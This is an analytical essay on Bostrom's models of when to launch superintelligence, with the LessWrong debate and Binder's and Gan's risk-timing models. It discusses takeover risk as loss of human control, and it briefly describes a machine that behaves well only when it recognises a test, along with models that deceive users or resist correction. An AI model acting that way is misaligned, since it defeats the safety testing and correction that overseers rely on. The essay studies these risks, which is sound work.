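Critics often compare building a superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that people can stay safe by refusing to play Russian roulette, but nobody alive can stay safe by refusing to build a superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and everyone else alive today will die within decades. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

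He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without it, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of a fatal heart attack each day. The operation might kill the patient, but if it succeeds, they gain many years in better health. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how much the patient minds risk, how good life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon become available.

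Bostrom is right that doing nothing isn't safe. But his heart patient has months to live and the average person has decades, and people with decades left rarely agree to an operation that will probably kill them. This operation would also be on everybody at once rather than on a single patient.

The figure of 170,000 covers deaths from every cause, so a superintelligence would have to end accidents and violence as well as disease and ageing to prevent them all. The calculation that follows uses only the average lifespan with and without a superintelligence, not this figure.

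### The go/no-go model

Suppose the world must either launch a superintelligence now or never launch one. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, they have 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives the average person an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, so it lengthens life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

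If the superintelligence never defeats ageing and success brings only 60 years, the condition becomes *x* < 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

For the general version, let *m₀* be a person's chance of dying in any given year without a superintelligence, and *m₁* the chance after a successful launch. If the chance is the same every year, the average remaining life is 1/*m* years, so a one in 40 chance means another 40 years on average. Let *q₀* and *q₁* stand for how good a year of life is before and after. Not launching is worth *q₀*/*m₀*, and launching is worth (1 − *x*)*q₁*/*m₁*. Launching is better when

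*x* < 1 − (*q₀m₁*)/(*q₁m₀*)

The table gives the highest risk of universal death at which launching still helps the average person.

| Value of a year after success | If success brings 1,400 years | If success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| The same as a year now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as much | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as much | 99.7% | 93.3% |

The left-hand threshold barely depends on the figure of 1,400 years, since with 400 years it is still 90%. It depends far more on whether people value a year of life in the distant future as much as one now. Suppose they value each year 3% less than the year before, the middle rate in Bostrom's later models. This has the same effect as adding three percentage points to the annual chance of dying, both before and after the launch. The threshold becomes 1 − 0.0307/0.055, or about 44%. That is still a very high risk to accept, but less than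 half the figure people usually quote.

The model also compares launching now only with never launching, which few of Bostrom's opponents want, not even Yudkowsky and Soares. Bostrom built further models to work out how long to wait.

### Where the 1,400 years come from

In developed countries, a healthy person in their early twenties has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year. If medicine could keep everyone's risk at that level permanently, the average remaining life would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. The 40-year figure is life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, rounded.

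Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative because most deaths at age 20 have external causes such as accidents, which a superintelligence might also reduce, and because he leaves out more radical possibilities such as backup copies of minds. The figure is optimistic in other ways. It depends on the treatment arriving soon after the launch, making an 80-year-old as healthy as a 20-year-old, and reaching everybody. It also depends on society staying about as safe as a rich country at peace for over a thousand years, which no society has done.

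Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, where it started a long argument. When a reader complained that Bostrom could just as well have chosen a million years or a billion, he agreed that he had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. He added that in his fuller models even a billion years wouldn't always mean launching at once. This is because the discounted threshold rises only from 44% to 45% even if life after success is endless.

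Other readers raised possibilities that the simple model leaves out, and we can put most of them into it.

The treatment might reach only some people. One commenter imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live for 1,400 years. The average remaining life would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the highest acceptable risk would be roughly one in 80,000. If a tenth of humanity got the treatment, the highest acceptable risk would be 77%, but the other nine-tenths would face that risk without getting the treatment.

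Another commenter worried less about death than about permanent servitude under whoever controls the machine. If there were a 10% chance that everyone would spend 1,400 years in a condition as bad as ordinary life is good, the acceptable risk of universal death would fall from 97% to about 77%. Each percentage point of servitude risk therefore lowers the acceptable risk of extinction by about two points. Bostrom limits the paper to what he calls mundane considerations, leaving out subjects like aliens and simulated universes. One reader supposed that he had left out fates worse than death for the same reason, but another replied that such fates happen every day.

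Medicine might stop ageing without superintelligence. If there is a 20% chance of this, the average person can already expect 0.2 × 1,400 + 0.8 × 40 = 312 years, and the threshold falls to about 78%. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would be a good reason to wait longer. He models what would happen if death rates fell but, as one commenter pointed out, never estimates how likely such a fall is.

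Of these changes, only the one in which almost nobody gets the treatment brings the threshold near zero. If the treatment works and people can get it, the average person alive today has a great deal to gain.

### Who gains most from speed

The average person in the model has 40 years left, but an 85-year-old may have only five. If success brings 1,400 years of life, this difference hardly affects the threshold, which is 99.6% for someone with five years left and 95.7% for someone with 60. If success adds just 20 years to each life, the thresholds are 80% and 25%. Age also affects how long people can wait, since a healthy 20-year-old will probably still be alive when a safer machine is ready and an 85-year-old probably won't.

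Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch of superintelligence than people who are comfortable, if they consider only their own interests. Those with bad lives have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick may die before a safer launch is possible.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, so they should favour a shorter timeline than someone who counts everybody's interests equally. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. According to Bostrom, the younger populations of poor countries narrow the gap in remaining years but do not close it, so people there cannot wait longer than people in rich countries.

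This argument assumes that the poor will get the treatment. Bostrom leaves most questions about who shares in the benefits out of the paper, but they matter more to this argument than to any other in it. A prioritarian who expects the rich to live for centuries while the poor still die at 65 has no reason to hurry for the sake of the poor.

The old are also not obviously worse off than the young, since they have already had more life. Bostrom asks us to imagine a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic disease, which will kill each of them at 30. There is one dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. If years already lived counted against a person, the 10-year-old would have the stronger claim, and Bostrom finds this implausible. He thinks comparing whole lifespans makes more sense. In rich countries, people aged around 80 can expect the shortest total lives, because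 the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already outlived nearly everyone. This comparison would therefore still favour a shorter timeline there. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the result unclear.

On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, the best timeline is much longer. This view holds that dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond 70 adds little, just as a full cup can hold no more. A 30-year-old who will probably reach 70 without the technology therefore gains almost nothing from 1,400 years of life. They should accept at most a 50% risk if success would double the quality of their remaining years, and no risk if it wouldn't improve them. People over 70 have little to lose either way, so a prioritarian would worry mainly about the young, who might not reach 70.

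Bostrom rejects the full cup. He suspects that people who find it attractive are thinking of illness, loneliness and the loss of friends, which make extra years less appealing now but which a successful launch would remove. He cites a 1998 study by Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues, in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over said they would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

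That is good evidence that old people want to live, and it counts against the idea that a life is complete at 70. But it fits poorly with another of Bostrom's assumptions, that life would become twice as good. If a patient won't trade more than one month in twelve for excellent health, then excellent health makes a year at most about 9% better for them. With that improvement instead of a doubling, the threshold in the version where success brings 60 years would be 39% instead of 67%. Bostrom expects life to improve in other ways too, so a doubling is still possible, but better health alone wouldn't produce it.

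### Children and people not yet born

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected on LessWrong that ordinary people want things the model doesn't count. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom had discussed children in the paper. A grandmother might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, while they might want an earlier one for her sake. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. He responded to the wish for an understandable world by saying that most people don't understand the devices they already use, and that AI could explain a lot. He admitted that the wish for humanity to survive needed an analysis that he had "lamely" set aside.

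The cancelling works only between people who are alive at the same time. A grandmother who hopes for great-grandchildren gets no concern back from them to offset her own, and neither does someone who wants humanity to continue. To add such a wish to the model, suppose someone cares as much about humanity's survival as about the rest of their own natural life, and expects humanity to survive if nobody launches. With 1,400 years of life on offer and no discounting, the threshold falls only from 97% to 94%. If they discount at 3% a year, it falls from 44% to 28%.

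Concern for humanity's survival affects the choice of launch date more when waiting makes the machine safer. One commenter reran Bostrom's basic timing model with an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year. A purely selfish person would launch after eight months, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations would wait 11 years. The longer wait would reduce the risk of extinction from about 19% to about 6%, and they could still expect to live for about 1,000 years. Many people who care mostly about themselves and their families would probably accept that trade.

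Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went further and called the paper's moral starting point "deeply sociopathic". He pointed out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on tiny chances of immortality. By the formula, people with 40 years left should accept a 95% risk of extinction for a 5% chance of 1,400 years, because 0.05 × 1,400 = 70 expected years, which is more than 40. If every generation had accepted such gambles, humanity would almost certainly have died out long ago. On a strict person-affecting view, the only thing wrong with that outcome would be the deaths themselves. Most people who are glad to be alive will find that hard to accept.

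It is still unfair to call the view "sociopathic", because the view counts a stranger's life as much as one's own. Another commenter noted that some very altruistic people hold person-affecting views, because they care about helping those who exist and see no duty to create more people. Someone else doubted that the public cares much about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad. Habryka replied that governments plan for climate change and nuclear waste decades or centuries ahead, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile. Both can be right, since people may care much less about future generations than about their own parents and still care enough to wait a few years.

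Bostrom thinks the person-affecting view may deserve seats in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which rival moral theories are represented and have to compromise, but he doesn't claim that the view is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He has written several papers on what follows from the impersonal view, and he rightly sees working out the implications of a different theory as normal philosophy. The paper's title also limits it to "Existing People". But in such a parliament, the members representing future generations would bring his own 2003 argument, and they might win a compromise like the bargain of 11 years for a tenth of one's life expectancy.

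### Whether people would take the gamble

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom suggests asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects the person to dismiss the question rudely rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

Bostrom accepts that people dislike this kind of gamble. Few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, although the average outcome is the same as not playing. He allows for this by assuming that each extra year adds less value than the one before. Using a typical figure from health economics, he makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Someone with 40 years left would then take the coin toss only if winning gave them at least about 102 years. But in the go/no-go model, the threshold falls only from 97%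 to 93%, because 1,400 years is so much more than 102.

A person would need a power below about 0.2 to turn down a coin toss for 1,400 years. Haggstrom's average person may be that cautious. More likely, they don't believe anyone can promise them 1,400 years, or they care about things other than the length of their own life. Making the model more averse to risk captures neither of those reasons. Haggstrom considers the reply that people are confused about what they want and that others should hurry on their behalf. He isn't against all paternalism, but he rejects a version that offers longer lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

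A commenter on the LessWrong version proposed another test of our reaction to the numbers. A footnote in the paper lets *x* be the expected share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everybody does. The formula therefore gives the same answer for a machine that has a 97% chance of killing everyone and for one that is certain to kill 97% of people and lets the rest live 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second machine monstrous, but if we care at all about humanity's future, the first is worse, because it will probably leave nobody alive.

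Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to say the model shows a 97% risk to be "acceptable", since it shows only that life expectancy rises at risks up to that level. He also said that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the second offer leaves some people with far longer lives than others, which egalitarians may mind. The point about inequality is fair. The distinction between killing and allowing progress is weaker, because a developer who launches knowing that it will probably kill everyone is doing more than allowing progress.

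### Consent

A surgeon needs the patient's permission. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Haggstrom (2025) describes a taxi driver who is waiting at a rising bridge with you and your two closest relatives in the back. The driver at least asks your permission to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and you would refuse.

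Haggstrom complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", and finds this shockingly elitist. He thinks the support of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum for building a superintelligence, which he considers the most momentous act in human history. He doesn't demand that all eight billion people agree, which would amount to a ban.

The taxi analogy makes refusing look easier than it is, because the passengers would gain only five minutes. If one of them were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the bridge, that passenger might beg the driver to jump, and the others would have to weigh a life against a risk to all of them. This is closer to Bostrom's picture of the old and the young, and asking the passengers matters more here because they no longer want the same thing. Even a majority vote would expose a large minority to a risk it had rejected.

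Supporters of speed can answer that nobody asks the dying to consent to a delay either. That is true, and a government that banned the technology would owe the dying an explanation. But old age would kill them even if nobody had thought of building a superintelligence, whereas the developer would create a new danger for people who had not agreed to it.

Bostrom came closest to answering this when Kulveit objected that the surgery analogy leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can inform whoever decides. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. He is probably right, so the decision-maker's motives matter. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational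 gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. A company's leaders might therefore be willing to gamble when the public wouldn't.

### What the paper recommends

Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as support for acceleration and retreat to its technical qualifications when challenged. Bostrom called this "plausible" and said he has no talent for staying on message. Haggstrom, who is angrier, calls the paragraph that limits the analysis to existing people a "deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this half first, since a superintelligence might arrive before the other half. He fears that the paper will encourage policymakers and people like Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

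The abstract was likely to reach more readers than the paper's qualifications. Marginal Revolution, a widely read economics blog, shared it in February 2026 in a post titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. In the abstract, Bostrom names the person-affecting stance but also writes that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". His statement that the analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy comes much later, in the body of the paper. Habryka also has a point about the wording, because in the conclusion Bostrom calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this depends on whose interests count. The wording is also more confident on Bostrom's website, where it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, than on LessWrong, where it "becomes plausible".

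Bostrom offers the motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a practical conclusion. He means that developers should move quickly towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with broadly human-level abilities), then be ready to slow down before they scale it up and release it widely, when a short pause might do the most good. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong but doesn't reject every pause, and he doesn't recommend launching at a 97% risk or as soon as a machine is ready. His advice comes from the timing models, in which developers can wait and make the machine safer. The 97% threshold comes from a calculation in which the only alternative to launching today is never launching, so it doesn't justify skipping the pause.

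## How long it is worth waiting for safety

A developer who thinks today's risk is too high can do more safety research and launch next year, or in twenty years. During the delay, people go on dying and some other catastrophe may come first. The practical question is when another year of safety research stops being worth those deaths and that risk.

### State risk and step risk

Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which build up the longer one stays in a situation, from step risks, which come from making a transition. Travellers camped under an unstable cliff face a state risk, because each night brings some chance of a rockfall. If their only way out is an old rope bridge, crossing it is a step risk, however long they wait first. They can reduce the step risk by spending their days mending the bridge, but the state risk adds up while they do.

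Launching a superintelligence carries a one-time step risk, while remaining in a world without one carries state risks that build up over time. People who disagree about speed often count different state risks. On the impersonal view, almost the only reason not to wait is that humanity might die out or ruin its future in the meantime. On the person-affecting view, every ordinary death during the wait is also a reason.

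### Binder's condition

Damon Binder's 2021 model turns this into a rule. He assumes that a developer can launch at any time, that an aligned superintelligence secures humanity's future for good, and that an unaligned one kills everyone. Let *P*(*t*) be the chance that a launch after *t* years would be safe. Let *n* be the hazard rate of extinction, meaning the chance per year that humanity dies out, given that it hasn't done so yet. The chance of surviving until the launch is *e*^(−*nt*), so the overall chance of a good outcome is

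*W*(*t*) = *e*^(−*nt*) · *P*(*t*)

Waiting helps as long as *W* is still rising. Its rate of change is *e*^(−*nt*) · [*P*′(*t*) − *nP*(*t*)], so the developer should wait while

*P*′(*t*) / *P*(*t*) > *n*

and launch when the two sides are equal. Suppose a launch today is 80% likely to be safe, and another year's work would make that 82%. The chance of success grows by 2/80, or 2.5%, so the year is worth waiting unless humanity has more than a 2.5% chance of dying out during it.

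If the extinction hazard never falls, humanity is certain to die out eventually, so Binder's rule implies launching at some point, however dangerous the machine still is. This is less alarming than it sounds, because extinction takes 500 years on average at a hazard of 0.2% a year, and the model gives no value to the years humanity would survive before then.

### One example on two moral views

Suppose the risk of a catastrophic launch is 20% today, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. After *t* years the risk is *p* = 0.2 × 0.9^*t*, which is the same as 0.2*e*^(−*rt*) with *r* = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105. Since *P* = 1 − *p*, Binder's condition says to launch when *rp*/(1 − *p*) = *n*, which gives a target risk of

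*p** = *n* / (*n* + *r*)

If the only reason not to wait is a 0.2% yearly chance of extinction, the target is 0.002/0.107, or about 1.9%. The risk takes about 22.5 years to fall that far.

Bostrom does the calculation for people already alive. He takes their yearly chance of dying to be *m₀* = 1/40 before the launch and *m₁* = 1/1,400 after a successful one. Their expected remaining years are then

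*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m₀t*))/*m₀* + *e*^(−*m₀t*) · (1 − *p*)/*m₁*

The first term is the time they live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the rate of change to zero gives

*p** = (*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*)

With these inputs the target is about 18.6%, and the risk falls from 20% to that level in about eight months. If life after success were endless, *m₁* would be zero and the formula would be Binder's, with *m₀* in place of *n*. So both moral views lead to essentially the same rule. Their dates differ so much because the hazard is 0.2% a year under one view and 2.5% under the other.

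All these inputs are illustrative, and the shorter wait is very sensitive to them. If the risk fell by 9.5% a year instead of 10%, eight months would become three and a half. That matters less than it might seem, because the exact date hardly affects how well people do:

| Launch after | Risk at launch | Chance that humanity comes through | Average remaining life of people alive now |
|---|---|---|---|
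| No wait | 20.0% | 80.0% | 1,120 years |
| 8 months | 18.6% | 81.3% | 1,121 years |
| 3 years | 14.6% | 84.9% | 1,112 years |
| 11 years | 6.3% | 91.7% | 1,006 years |
| 22.5 years | 1.9% | 93.8% | 800 years |

Waiting three years instead of eight months reduces the life expectancy of people alive today by less than 1% and raises humanity's chance of survival by more than three percentage points. Someone who gives even a little weight to future generations should choose the longer wait.

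The example also shows that the 97% threshold depends heavily on leaving out the option of waiting. If a year's work removes a tenth of the risk, someone who counts only the life-years of existing people should not launch while the risk is above 18.6%.

An impersonal planner would launch immediately only if the extinction hazard were about 2.6% a year or more, which is why the war Yudkowsky expected mattered so much to his argument. At 1% a year, the planner would still do best to wait about eight years.

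A government that estimates the hazard to its own survival at 1% a year should, for its own sake, launch once the risk falls to 8.7%, but humanity would do better to wait until it falls to 1.9%. Binder therefore warns that spreading a safety technique could backfire by lowering the risk enough to tempt a selfish actor but not enough for everyone else. This worry is reasonable if something might have restrained that actor before the risk fell that far without the technique. Otherwise, the actor would have launched at 8.7% a few years later anyway.

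### How many people die during the wait

Bostrom's annual death rate of 1/40 gives the right average remaining life, but it puts too many of the deaths in the first few years. At that rate, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year, whereas the real number is about 62 million a year. The model gives everyone the same chance of dying every year, but most people alive today are young enough that their deaths are decades away.

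The real death rate is just under 0.8% a year and will rise as the people now alive get older, perhaps to 0.9% in ten years. Putting 0.9% into the formula gives a target risk of about 7.2%, which takes nearly ten years to reach. So on the person-affecting view, the best wait in this example is closer to ten years than to eight months. Bostrom's other timing results also start from 1/40, so at least the shorter waits among them are probably too short.

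Individuals also differ widely from the average. An 85-year-old with a one in five chance of dying each year should want an immediate launch at any risk up to about 65%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country is already about as safe as they would be after a successful launch, and from self-interest alone should want roughly what the impersonal planner wants.

### Why fast and slow safety progress both favour an early launch

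Bostrom calculates the best wait for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. These are some of his results for the basic model, without discounting:

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait | 58 years |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14 years | 36 years |
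| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

It is worth waiting longest when the starting risk is high and research reduces it slowly, but still fast enough to matter. If research removes 90% of the risk each year, the machine is soon safe enough that further waiting gains little. Waiting also gains little if research removes only 0.1% a year, because the risk barely changes while people keep dying.

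The risk people would accept in an immediate launch therefore varies widely across the table. With fast progress the target risk is about 1%. With progress of 0.1% a year it is 93%, so people would be launching a machine that will probably kill them because they have given up on making it safer. The target is also high on the impersonal view, where Binder's formula gives 67% for progress that slow and an extinction hazard of 0.2%. Waiting makes sense only if safety research works, but someone who believed that it hardly works would have a better reason to look for another way to build the machine than to launch this one.

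Discounting the future usually lengthens the wait. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the distant centuries that a successful launch would bring count for less, while the danger of dying next year counts almost in full. A 50% risk that falls by a tenth a year then justifies waiting 11.3 years instead of 9.4. Discounting also produces some absurd results, such as a best wait of 612 years for an 80% risk falling by 0.1% a year. Everyone whose interests the model counts would be dead by then, so in practice this means never launching.

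If life after the launch is much better than life now, discounting shortens the wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner. If it is twice as good and the risk is 50%, the wait is 7.7 years with a discount rate of 1.5% and 5.7 years with a rate of 5%. But the prospect of a better life can shorten the wait only so far, because it also makes survival more important. Even if life afterwards were infinitely good, people with a 3% discount rate should not launch at once when the risk is above 34% and falling by a tenth a year.

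Risk aversion adds a little more caution. Assume again that life becomes twice as good and the discount rate is 3%. With Bostrom's middle estimate of how much people dislike gambling with their lives, the wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4 when the risk starts at 50%. The risk at launch is still about 21%. If progress is only 1% a year and the risk starts at 80% or more, people launch at a risk of 58–60%.

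### Before and after AGI is available

Safety probably doesn't improve at a steady rate, so Bostrom divides the wait into the time before AGI is available and any deliberate pause afterwards. Before AGI, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once AGI is available, they can study it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that point, followed by slower progress as the easier problems run out.

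He assumes that research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, either 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. If the five-year rate is 5%, a risk of 20% falls to about 14% after 3.6 months, 10% after 16 months and 8% after 6.3 years. Nearly half of the initial risk is removed in the first 16 months, and much less in the next five years.

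On these assumptions, short pauses are usually best. If AGI were available today, a 20% or 50% risk would justify a pause of 1.3 years, and an 80% risk would justify 6.3 years. If AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then, a 50% risk today also justifies a pause of 1.3 years.

Bostrom's main table has 44 combinations in which some pause is best, and in 32 of them the pause lasts exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. These are the points at which he assumes that safety progress slows down. The calculation therefore supports pausing for as long as safety research is going well, but the specific lengths come from his assumptions. If he had assumed that the windfall lasted three years, three-year pauses would probably be common.

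Bostrom also considers what would happen if developers could choose how fast to reach AGI. With AGI five years away and a risk of 20%, the best plan is to reach it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, because a year of research on AGI itself removes more risk than a year of preparation. At a risk of 80%, the best plan is to take the full five years and then pause for another 2.2. "Swift to harbor, slow to berth" is a fair summary of these results. But the calculation assumes that hurrying has no drawbacks and that the pause will happen. A developer who hurried might reach AGI with a rival close behind and no time to pause.

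The death rate may also change when AGI arrives. If new weapons or a war doubled it, the 6.3-year pause at an 80% risk would shrink to 2.6 years. If medicine had already cut it to the level expected after a successful launch, the pause would grow to 18 years, or 34 with a discount rate of 1.5%. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall, since new treatments need long trials before they reach many people.

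In the model, people who repeat this calculation every year eventually stop waiting, because the target risk stays the same while the actual risk falls towards it. Real people may be less consistent. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to swim but hesitates at the cold water each time. He adds that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to put off the launch.

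The paper's analysis supports accelerationists less than its abstract suggests. One LessWrong commenter, who puts the risk of AI ruin well above 50%, pointed out that even on Bostrom's analysis, pauses of several years make sense under a broad range of assumptions.

### Safety tests

In Bostrom's last model, unlike the earlier ones, the developer doesn't know the risk. It starts by treating seven values between 1% and 99% as equally likely, with an average of 50%. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, the developer tests the machine. The machine fails with a probability equal to its true risk at that moment, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five.

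Even a test this crude is informative. By the time of the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. A pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. The best plan is then to make the launch date depend on the test results, launching early after a run of passes and continuing to work after failures.

Testing can delay a launch or bring it forward, and it can lower or raise the risk. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it delays the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.1 and cuts the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because the developer launches sooner when a machine keeps passing its tests. Existing people gain in both cases by the model's measure, though an impersonal planner might object to the second.

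The model also assumes that tests are unusually reliable. An unsafe machine that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would pass every time, and the developer would become more confident with each pass. Bostrom makes the separate point that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch when the machine fails.

### Gan's ceiling and deadline

A government may want to promise its citizens that the danger will never exceed some level, and its industry that development won't fall far enough behind for a foreign rival to take the lead. It may care more about keeping these promises than about choosing the best launch date. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when a government could keep both.

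Gan, an economist, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The chance per month of a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) · *F*′] · *e*^(−*S*)

*F* is the capability of the company's best model, and *F*′ is how fast it rises. The term *h* is a state risk, which comes from having a model of that capability in use, and *k* is a step risk, which comes from each advance to a stronger model. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the danger from every later model.

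The danger of waiting here comes from living with powerful AI that nobody has made safe, whereas in Binder's example it came from living in a world without superintelligence.

Gan takes most of the inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements. At full speed, 18 months pass between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. The chance of catastrophe during that period is 75%, with three-quarters of the danger in the last three months. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so the deadline allows every milestone to be delayed by up to 12 months. The ceiling on danger is about 4.9% a month for three companies combined. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months.

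Without any safety knowledge, simply having the final model in use would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Bringing the danger down that far takes about 5.8 halvings. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at Gan's estimate of the research's productivity, and all of them would take 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. So if safety research is less than 17.2/30, or about 57%, as productive as Gan estimates, no rule can keep both promises.

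Gan describes a rule that comes close to this limit. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then repeats its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development work that would have taken half of it takes only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. Following this rule keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as estimated. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. If the research is as productive as estimated, the chance is 2%.

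This means customers get nothing from the company for 30 months, so they lose all the value of its services over the first two years and 13% of it over five. If a government could rule out productivity below the estimate, the rule of this type with the smallest loss to customers would require only 7.5 months of pure safety research. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the value over five years, though still about half over the first two, and the chance of catastrophe would again be 8%.

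The 8% is a result of the simulation, and the promise does not guarantee it. If the danger stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. To promise 8%, a government would need to limit the total danger instead of the monthly rate.

Gan and Bostrom seem to disagree about when to pause. Bostrom prefers a late pause, when researchers can work on the real machine. In Gan's basic scenario, it is best to pause at the start, because knowledge gained early protects people from every later model. A year's pause then cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. But if stronger models make the research three times as productive, and half of the early knowledge stops being useful by the end, the best pause starts in the tenth month. Even in that case, the chance of catastrophe is 27% with the best pause and 30% with a pause at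 the start. Gan's timeline also starts with an AI that can already do all of a software engineer's work, so an early pause in Gan's scenarios is not very early by Bostrom's standards.

Slowing down can also do harm. If safety research achieves nothing, holding back the computing power used for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because people live with dangerous models for longer. Requiring the company to do its research with older models raises the chance by about 17 points, because most of the extra time comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

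### If nobody knows how well safety research works

Everything so far depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk, and nobody has measured that. Bostrom tries rates from zero to 99% a year and asks readers on LessWrong not to fixate on the specific numbers. Gan estimates that a month's research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger, but this figure rests on a judgment by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement. The Project judged that a system of outside safety assessments would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a year's pause and calculates how productive research would have to be to produce the same result.

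No government could therefore honestly give Gan's guarantee today, because it couldn't rule out productivity below 57% of that estimate. Nor could it honestly give any exact launch date from Bostrom's tables.

Even when the rate is unknown, the possibility that research works should count. If the risk is again 20%, with an even chance that research removes a tenth of it each year and an even chance that it does nothing, the best wait becomes shorter. On the impersonal view, with an extinction hazard of 0.2%, it falls from 22.5 years to 17. On the person-affecting view, it falls from about ten years to four with a death rate of 0.9%, and with Bostrom's 2.5% the best choice is to launch at once. The impersonal case for waiting therefore holds even with a great deal of doubt about safety research, while such doubt weakens the case based on people now alive much more.

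These figures apply to a developer who picks a launch date in advance and learns nothing while waiting. A developer who could see after five years that the research was making no progress could stop waiting. On the impersonal view, those five years would have reduced humanity's chance of a good future by about 1%. About 300 million people would also have died, some of whom an earlier launch might have saved.

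It is hard to see how anyone could measure how fast the risk from superintelligence is falling. Engineers can measure how fast aeroplanes get safer by counting crashes, but no superintelligence has been launched, so there are no failures to count. Researchers can measure whether present models deceive their users or resist correction less often over time. But to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from those measurements, they have to assume what they are trying to find out, that methods that work on today's models will also work on much more capable ones.

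## Whether faster progress adds to other dangers or ends them sooner

Other things besides a superintelligence might destroy humanity. Several countries have nuclear weapons, and terrorists may one day be able to design viruses. Some people argue that faster progress would help protect us from such dangers. A friendly superintelligence could protect everyone from them, as Yudkowsky hoped one would from nanotechnology, and a richer world would spend more on protection. If this is right, even someone who cares only about humanity's survival should want faster progress.

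### The time of perils

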